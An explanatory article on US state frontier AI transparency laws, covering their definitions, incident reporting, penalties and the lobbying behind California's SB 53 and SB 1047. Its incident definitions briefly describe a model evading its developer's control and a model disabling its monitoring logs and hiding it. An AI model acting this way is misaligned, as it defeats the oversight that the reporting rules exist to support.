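# How frontier AI transparency laws are drafted and negotiated

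## What does a frontier AI transparency law require, and how is one passed?

A frontier AI transparency law requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the risk of very large harms, and to report to the government when certain things go wrong. California adopted the first state law of this type in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. A similar bill failed in Utah in March 2026, and members of Congress introduced a federal one, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The three state laws do not require developers to hold a licence, or models to meet a set level of safety before release.

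The three laws share most of their wording, including some whole sentences. Their core obligations are so similar that the states have in effect created a national standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The copying makes it easier to study how lawmakers bargain, because where a later text departs from an earlier one, somebody usually wanted the change and somebody else accepted it.

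### The terms

Only developers of frontier models have duties under these laws. SB 53, enacted as the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same wording. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) charts estimates that place xAI's Grok 4 above this threshold and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet below it. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

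Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone who downloads them can run those models on their own machines. A thief who copied a developer's unpublished weights could do the same, outside the developer's control.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following in that incident:

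- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that could guide an amateur through making and releasing a pathogen poses a catastrophic risk. Lawmakers excluded harm from information that is available elsewhere in substantially similar form, such as in a public textbook, as well as lawful federal activity and lost share value. The harm must also come from one incident, so a thousand small frauds by the same model would not legally count as a catastrophe.

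A safety framework (the statutory term is "frontier AI framework") describes how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI released one, its Frontier Governance Framework, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. The company designed it to fit the three states' requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A transparency report covers a single model, and the developer publishes it no later than the day the model is released. Developers issued similar documents before any state required them. For example, OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Under all three laws, a system card with the required contents counts as a transparency report.

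Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. They also include loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with model weights, but only if these cause death or bodily injury, so copying a model's weights does not by itself trigger the reporting duty. A fourth kind of incident requires no injury. For example, a developer must report a model that, during ordinary work inside the company, switches off the logs used to monitor it and hides having done so, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

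In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer has kept to its own framework and the related duties. Only Illinois requires one. If a company promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor looks for evidence that the company ran those tests. This differs from an outside evaluation of the model, which examines what the model can do.

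### What the three state laws have in common

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, how it secures unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. Developers decide what the framework says on each topic. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the September text.

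The developer writes its own framework, which the attorney general later enforces. A developer that commits to named tests risks a penalty if it skips one, and it can reduce that risk by promising less. New York's wording is slightly firmer, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. It is unclear whether a court would treat these wordings differently. A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

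Every frontier developer's transparency report on a new or substantially modified model must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. No clause requires them to involve outside evaluators, so a report stating that none took part would apparently be lawful.

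Developers don't have to make everything public. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

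Only the attorney general can go to court to seek the civil penalty for violating these requirements. Private citizens cannot sue over a missing framework or a late incident report. In New York's text and in the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face that penalty. Both texts also let a state agency itself levy $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts. In California, an employee who wins a whistleblower case can recover attorney's fees.

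The main differences are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
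| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower clauses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

### Where a text can change

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes and promotes it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In New York, Utah and Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator. The legislator and outside groups settle much of the first draft before anyone else sees it.

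That draft may have little to do with the final law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. Illinois senators later kept the bill number but used the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* to replace everything after the enacting clause with rules for frontier AI. A bill's introduction date is therefore a poor guide to when its text was written.

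A policy committee is normally the first place where legislators other than a bill's author can change its substance. In California this is the best-documented stage, because committee staff publish an analysis that lists supporters, opponents and recent amendments. Members can add requirements as well as remove them. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final text did not include them. In Utah a House committee replaced the whole of HB 286 with a substitute from the bill's own author, Representative Doug Fiefia. The vote on 27 January was eight in favour and none against, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

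Bills that cost the state money then go to an appropriations committee. These can include bills aimed at private companies. SB 53, for example, required the Office of Emergency Services to collect and review reports, and the committee analysis marks it "Fiscal: Yes". In California, each house's appropriations committee puts bills above a cost threshold on a list called the suspense file and decides them all in a single hearing. The chair reads out whether each bill passes, passes with amendments, or stops there. Witnesses do not testify, because legislative leaders and the chair have already settled the results in private. Although the committee's formal concern is cost, it can amend any clause, and the public record seldom shows who requested the changes.

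The full house can amend a bill again on the floor. Under a rule that California voters added to the state constitution in 2016, neither house may pass a bill until its final text has been in print and online for 72 hours, unless the governor declares an emergency. Each amendment restarts the 72-hour period, so the last practical day to change a bill is three days before the session ends. SB 53 was last amended on 5 September 2025, and the Assembly passed it on 12 September, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate had approved an earlier version in May, so it had to vote again on whether to accept the Assembly's text.

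California's governor can sign a frontier AI transparency bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned, but cannot edit it. A governor who wants different wording has to negotiate it before the legislature's last vote, using the possibility of a veto as leverage.

New York's governor can also obtain changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor had until the end of the year to act on it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). While a bill awaits her signature, the governor can offer to sign it on condition that the legislature passes a second bill amending it. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment because the state numbers each year's laws as chapters. It goes through both houses like any other bill, usually early in the next session.

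A chapter amendment can be as small as a new start date, but this one repealed the article of state law that the RAISE Act had created and put a new article in its place. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 8 January 2026 as S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and the governor signed it on 27 March, according to the tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original and amended texts share a name, which misleads even specialists. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lists New York's thresholds as 100 casualties and at least $100 million in computing costs. Both figures come from the June 2025 bill, and neither is in the amended law.

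Many bills never reach a governor. Utah's HB 286 reached the House floor, but never passed the House. FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows that members "circled" the bill on 5 February 2026, which postponed the vote but kept the bill on the calendar. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists its status as "filed", the label for a dead bill, with a last action on 6 March.

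### The main bills

The oldest of these bills, SB 1047, was much more than a transparency measure. Senator Scott Wiener's spring 2024 text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a Frontier Model Division within a state department that would have reviewed developers' yearly certification reports. The newest is the federal FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic backers, and the last action it records is the bill's referral to two House committees.

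| Bill | Author | Introduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener | 7 February 2024 | Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | 7 January 2025 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (S6953-B / A6453-B) | Sen. Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores | March 2025 | Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and its chapter amendment on 27 March 2026 |
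| Illinois SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen | 24 January 2025, as a lending bill; the Senate passed the AI text on 21 May 2026 | Gov. JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia | 19 January 2026 | Died in the House; last action 6 March 2026 |
| Federal H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | Rep. Jay Obernolte | 23 July 2026 | Pending in two House committees as of early September 2026 |

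## Why did California's bills turn from liability to transparency?

Senator Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophes that their models caused. Governor Newsom vetoed it and commissioned an expert report, and Wiener based most of a later bill, SB 53, on that report. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they try to prevent such catastrophes. The veto alone doesn't explain the change, because Newsom's stated reasons for it did not include liability.

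### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill, formally titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties and damage above $500 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the safety framework.

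Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. It also had to hire an outside auditor to check that it complied. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis that looks back at the earlier bill.

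The attorney general could have sought penalties if a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for repeat offences. A developer that had spent $200 million on that computing would have risked up to $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence.

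SB 1047 would also have affected tort law, under which people can sue those who carelessly harmed them. In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, interpreted the bill as making developers share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, with their share depending partly on the quality of their protocols. If a terrorist had used a model to make and release a pathogen, and the developer had skipped a test that its competitors routinely ran, the omission would have counted against the developer in court.

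### The August 2024 amendments

A month earlier, on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if she and her colleagues amended it. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

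The argument for this rested partly on Anthropic's experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting a policy of this kind and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company thought a state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily impose the wrong standards.

Wicks's committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had wanted the existing Government Operations Agency to have only the power to raise the threshold for covered models. Instead, the agency took over some of the division's functions and could set binding requirements for auditors. The final bill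 also created a Board of Frontier Models, so it kept state oversight without the division.

Legislators also replaced the bill's criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, another change Anthropic had requested. Under the bill, a company could still have been fined for lying to the state, but nobody could have been imprisoned for it.

The legal standard changed more subtly. The earlier text had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The new text required "reasonable care", a familiar common-law standard, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). A developer that tested as carefully as possible but was still unsure what its model might do would have been more likely to meet the new standard than the old one. Anthropic had objected to "reasonable assurance" and proposed that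 courts consider "reasonable care" after a catastrophe. Legislators adopted the phrase but also made it a duty beforehand, and Anthropic worried that auditors would have to judge whether companies had met it.

Anthropic's main concern was enforcement before any harm had occurred. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic said this power was much narrower than the old ones but still open to overreach.

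The amendments also set a separate threshold for models that one company makes by fine-tuning another's. Anthropic had suggested $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It did not get the changes it wanted to the customer checks required of cloud companies, the scope of the whistleblower protections, or the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it wanted to extend to 15 days. Wiener acknowledged that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had requested, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

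In its August letter, Anthropic put the new text about halfway between the original bill and its own version. It now believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Other critics still objected. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were more about optics than substance. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a follow-up letter to the Assembly speaker four days later, but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

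More than 150 organisations and individuals ended up opposing SB 1047, according to a Senate analysis cited by Pluribus News. They outnumbered supporters by more than three to one and included AI companies, venture capital firms and San Francisco's mayor. The amendments had won over at most one important company.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in his veto message of 29 September. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He wanted a law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their capabilities and risks were developing.

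He did not oppose state regulation itself. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors, which is hard to reconcile with an objection to liability.

The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto, saying the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as an AI hub (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported.

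Wiener had a point, but the two criticisms are compatible, since Newsom could have wanted a law that covered dangerous small models and exempted harmless uses of large ones. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perhaps the threshold mattered less to him when it triggered a duty to publish instead of a possible ban on release, or perhaps it was never his main objection. Transformer's September 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure, which may be right but is a journalist's judgement about motive.

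### The working group's report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to supply the analysis he had said was missing. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had lobbied against the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. MultiState was surprised that the draft's principles closely resembled the vetoed bill.

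The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so they would choose how to manage the risks and disclose what they did. Other people would then check. The group did not endorse any bill, but the passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted contain fairly specific advice:

- On transparency, developers should disclose the risks of their models, the measures they take against them, and how the two relate. The group's warning was the tobacco industry, which hid its own findings that smoking causes cancer.
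- On incidents, developers should have to report them and users should be able to. Reports from both would give the government more evidence than either alone.
- On whistleblowers, legislators should consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law. A company might release a model without the tests that its own policy requires, for example, and commit no offence.
- On third-party assessment, outsiders should evaluate the risks of models, because developers cannot disclose dangers that they have not noticed. Outside evaluators would also be more numerous, more varied and more independent.

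The group was less enthusiastic about computing thresholds. It thought they worked best as an easy first filter, and it wanted officials to be able to change them. According to Transformer, the report lacked any serious discussion of legal liability. The committee did quote one passage from it on how disclosure and verification could reduce companies' exposure to lawsuits by helping them show that they followed good practice.

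### From the report to SB 53

The Senate passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0 in May 2025, before the report came out. At that point, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that made it a transparency bill. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the working group and described the text as a work in progress.

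Wiener turned the report's advice on transparency into early versions of the safety framework (then called a safety and security protocol) and the transparency report. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the transparency report had to explain why the developer was releasing it anyway. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, traced this requirement to a sentence in the group's report about how developers justify safety decisions. The group had also warned that models used only inside a company might learn to evade oversight, so Wiener required developers to publish their assessments of that risk on a schedule they set themselves.

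The incident reporting rules followed the report in making some reporting mandatory and some voluntary. Developers had to tell the attorney general about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and members of the public could also report one. The attorney general had to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's.

The whistleblower clauses protected employees who reported company activities that they had reasonable cause to believe posed a catastrophic risk, even if those activities were legal. They also protected employees who reported violations of SB 53 itself, including a developer's failure to run a test it had promised in its protocol. These protections closed the gap the working group had described.

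Wiener did much less on third-party assessment. His text required developers only to disclose any use of outside assessors. A week later, the privacy committee added mandatory audits, but these were later removed.

The July text also gave the attorney general power to redefine "large developer" from 2027, in line with the group's advice on thresholds. Even so, SB 53 contained much less than the bill Newsom had vetoed:

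| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, text of 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Required before training, with reasonable care as the standard | Required, with contents up to the developer |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published explanation |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
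| New liability for harm | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Supervising body | Board of Frontier Models | None; the attorney general enforces |

The biggest omission from SB 53 was any new liability for harm. Wiener advertised this, ending one social media post about the amendments with the words "No liability", as MultiState reported. Developers still faced penalties for breaking the bill's own rules, and people injured by a model could still sue under existing law, but the bill did nothing to help them win.

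He also dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. On 16 July the committee added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies under their own control. A company could comply by stating that it could not.

The result looks a lot like half of what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. Companies publish a protocol they design themselves, the state punishes dishonesty and broken promises, and incident reports are due in 15 days. The other half of Anthropic's proposal, liability after a catastrophe, is missing. The working group had arrived at similar ideas and the companies already had voluntary policies of this kind, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Wiener worked from Anthropic's letter.

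Neither the governor, in his veto message, nor the working group had told Wiener to abandon liability. The most likely explanation is political. Venture capital firms and trade groups had attacked liability loudly in 2024, and the governor would find it awkward to veto a bill drawn from his own experts' report. This is an inference, because Wiener gave no reason in his press release for leaving liability out.

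The turn to transparency reduced opposition, which may have been its aim. The committee's July analysis of SB 53 lists six opponents, and four of them, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would reconsider if Wiener amended the bill. SB 1047 had 150 or more opponents, but the comparison is not quite fair because SB 53's new text was only eight days old at the time of the hearing. The Chamber and its allies wrote that they "greatly appreciate" the new approach to transparency and liability. They also repeated some of their old arguments and quoted Newsom's veto message to object to SB 53's focus on large developers.

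### Does disclosure give up prevention?

The case for disclosure starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Legislators who act early may require measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53 lets legislators act early without settling on particular measures, because developers disclose what they do, the government learns from it, and later rules can rest on that evidence. Cuéllar, who helped to lead the working group, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a defence of his own approach.

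Some voluntary disclosures show what such evidence might look like. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited both when it amended SB 53 to make developers publish their thresholds and what they would do on reaching them. Outside experts can test a model against a published threshold and check whether the developer's account is accurate. If several companies use the same test and it repeatedly misses a danger, legislators have a reason to require a better one. In 2024, Anthropic expected that stricter rules might make sense within two or three years, once companies knew which practices worked.

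The main objection to relying on transparency is that a company can comply while doing very little. Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies declare "very weak" practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as liability or insurance. Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53 by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

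Timing also matters, because disclosure helps legislators only if they learn of a danger before it causes a disaster. Near misses and worrying test results can warn them, but only if companies look for these signs and report them honestly. After legislators removed the audits, Transformer judged the bill more "trust" than "verify", because the state would depend heavily on insiders to reveal when a company broke its promises. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law but accept that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

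Liability would not necessarily have prevented much more harm than transparency. It too takes effect after the harm, and it deters a company only if the company expects to be caught and made to pay. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at a tenth of the training cost, which could be far less than the damage from a catastrophe. Lawsuits could have cost a company more, but only up to what it could pay. Wiener more clearly weakened prevention by dropping the other provisions: the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the compulsory shutdown capability, and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction on those grounds before anyone was hurt.

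Disclosure may yet strengthen liability. Transformer points out that published protocols could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. If four developers screen their models for help with biological weapons and a fifth does not, a victim's lawyer can show a jury the four protocols. The lawyer would still have to prove that the fifth company was responsible for what somebody else did with its model, which SB 1047 would have made easier.

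## Who bargains over these bills, and how do they influence the text?

People from AI developers, trade groups, investment firms, advocacy groups, universities and governors' offices bargain over these bills. Developers disagree among themselves about what a bill should contain, as do advocates, so a legislator can often find some support on each side for a compromise. Some organisations that argued over SB 1047 had changed their positions by the time of SB 53.

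### Developers

Anthropic has taken part more openly than its competitors. In 2024 it asked for specific changes to SB 1047, got some of them, and ended up mildly in favour. On 8 September 2025 it became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because he feared that its precise tests would soon be out of date. He preferred a law that made companies disclose how they tested their models, which he said Anthropic already did. Such a law requires little change from Anthropic and more from its less careful competitors. Anthropic therefore had reasons of both self-interest and safety to endorse SB 53, and the endorsement alone doesn't show which mattered more.

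By July 2026, Anthropic wanted stricter laws. It wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims. It also wanted governments to eventually have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Two years earlier, it had asked California to give the state only very narrow powers to act before any harm occurred.

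OpenAI wrote to Newsom in the summer of 2025 to argue that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Transformer described the request as a free pass for companies that followed federal or international guidelines. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted to "make the number of bills go down". Later that year, OpenAI lobbied New York's governor to align the RAISE Act with SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The two requests may be consistent, since a company that must already obey California's law has good reason to want the next state to copy it.

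Google and Meta said much less in public about SB 53. At an Assembly hearing on 11 September 2025, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. He answered that he couldn't speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Nobody from either company spoke at the hearing. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Meta called the bill "a positive step" after Newsom signed it.

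### Trade groups and investors

A company can let a trade group argue for it without taking a public position itself. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took a position on SB 53 that lobbyists call "oppose unless amended", which amounts to an offer to drop their opposition in return for changes. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as left of centre, opposed the bill outright.

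These industry groups had objected to SB 53's transparency duties and later whistleblower clauses, not to its first draft. Senate Judiciary Committee staff recorded no timely opposition when the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The groups kept their formal positions even after Wiener made large concessions. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so its list of opponents may overstate the remaining opposition.

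Tech:NYC, which lobbies for New York's technology companies, reportedly preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to that of California's SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* attributes this to unnamed sources, who also said that Governor Hochul's proposal to replace the bill with SB 53's text went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

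Investors have been the most consistent opponents of state regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested in a 2025 blog post that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unfairly restricting trade with other states. A court that accepted this argument could strike down even a mild state AI law. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network, a coalition that spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. One exception among investors is Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given money to the industry's main campaign group but publicly distanced himself from it in October 2026.

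### Advocates and experts

SB 53's three sponsors had different priorities. Encode, a youth-led group, argued that AI was following the same path as unregulated social media and that developers should have to keep the safety promises they had already made. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent her testimony on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, contrasting Stanford's 300 specialised chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million. The Secure AI Project's lobbyist only stated his support. The wider coalition included the Service Employees International Union and Tech Oversight California, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

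Whistleblower protection divided the advocates. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, had both supported early drafts of SB 53. The final text protected only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and both groups told the San Francisco Public Press they were unhappy with it. Oakland Privacy's Tracy Rosenberg said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

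Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower clause. He argued that if too many people qualified for the protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies. Encode also took the developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. As a sponsor, Encode wanted the bill to pass and had to defend the compromises that would get it through, while the Signals Network could judge one clause on its merits.

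Academic experts also disagreed about SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead the governor's working group, lobbied against the bill. Experts influenced the text of SB 53 mainly through that group.

Other experts help write bills directly. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has worked on AI bills in California, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that industry lobbyists arrived with requests to "remove 'shall's and replace them with 'may's". Changing that one word can turn a developer's duty to report an incident into a choice, even if the rest of the clause stays the same. Harris was describing lobbying in general and did not name a bill.

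### Governors and agencies

A governor who can veto a bill can also bargain over its wording. Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that SB 53's last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and stakeholders, and Wiener gave much the same account. Newsom signed the bill and praised it for protecting the public while letting the AI industry "continue to thrive". Hochul went further and had her own replacement text drafted after New York's legislature had voted.

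Agencies have a stake in these bills because the bills can add to or reduce their work and powers. SB 53's final amendments removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which companies the law covers, and gave the Department of Technology the job of recommending such changes to the legislature every year. Wiener announced this at a hearing but didn't say whether either agency had asked for it.

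### Letters, wording and witnesses

The most open way to influence a California bill is to write to the committee considering it. Staff summarise the main arguments in their analysis, which members can read before they vote. In September 2025 the California Chamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, hardly argued her case aloud, but referred members to the Chamber's letter and thanked the staff for including its concerns. Among supporters, Encode (2025) and its allies wrote on 7 August to Buffy Wicks, the Assembly Appropriations chair, while SB 53 was waiting for her committee's decision. That committee takes no testimony on suspense-file bills, so a letter is one of the few ways to put an argument to it on the record.

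"Technical assistance", which means commenting on a draft's wording, is less visible. An organisation can offer it without taking a position on the bill. A company might point out, for example, that a definition of "frontier model" would accidentally cover small models built on top of large ones. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, used the phrase to describe Anthropic's part in SB 53. Politico reported in July 2025 that Wiener had written to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". "Technical assistance" could equally describe correcting a definition or proposing to delete a duty, so outsiders cannot tell which a company did.

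Sponsorship gives a group influence from the first draft onwards. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Senate floor analysis, lists the bill's three sponsors as its "source". Sponsors also get to defend the bill in public. At the September hearing, the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each, and both of Wiener's came from sponsoring groups. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position on the bill.

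Testimony at that hearing could hardly have changed the text. The legislature had to pass the bill by the next day, and any amendment would have restarted the 72-hour waiting period. Members could only approve the bill or stop it, and they approved it 12 to 1. The same committee's July hearing had been early enough for members to add requirements.

Endorsements also tend to come late. Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 three days after the last amendments, so the announcement itself cannot have caused them, although a company can tell a bill's author privately what would win its support. KQED wrote that the endorsement might help the bill pass the legislature and persuade Newsom to sign it. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic stated in advance which amendments would earn its support.

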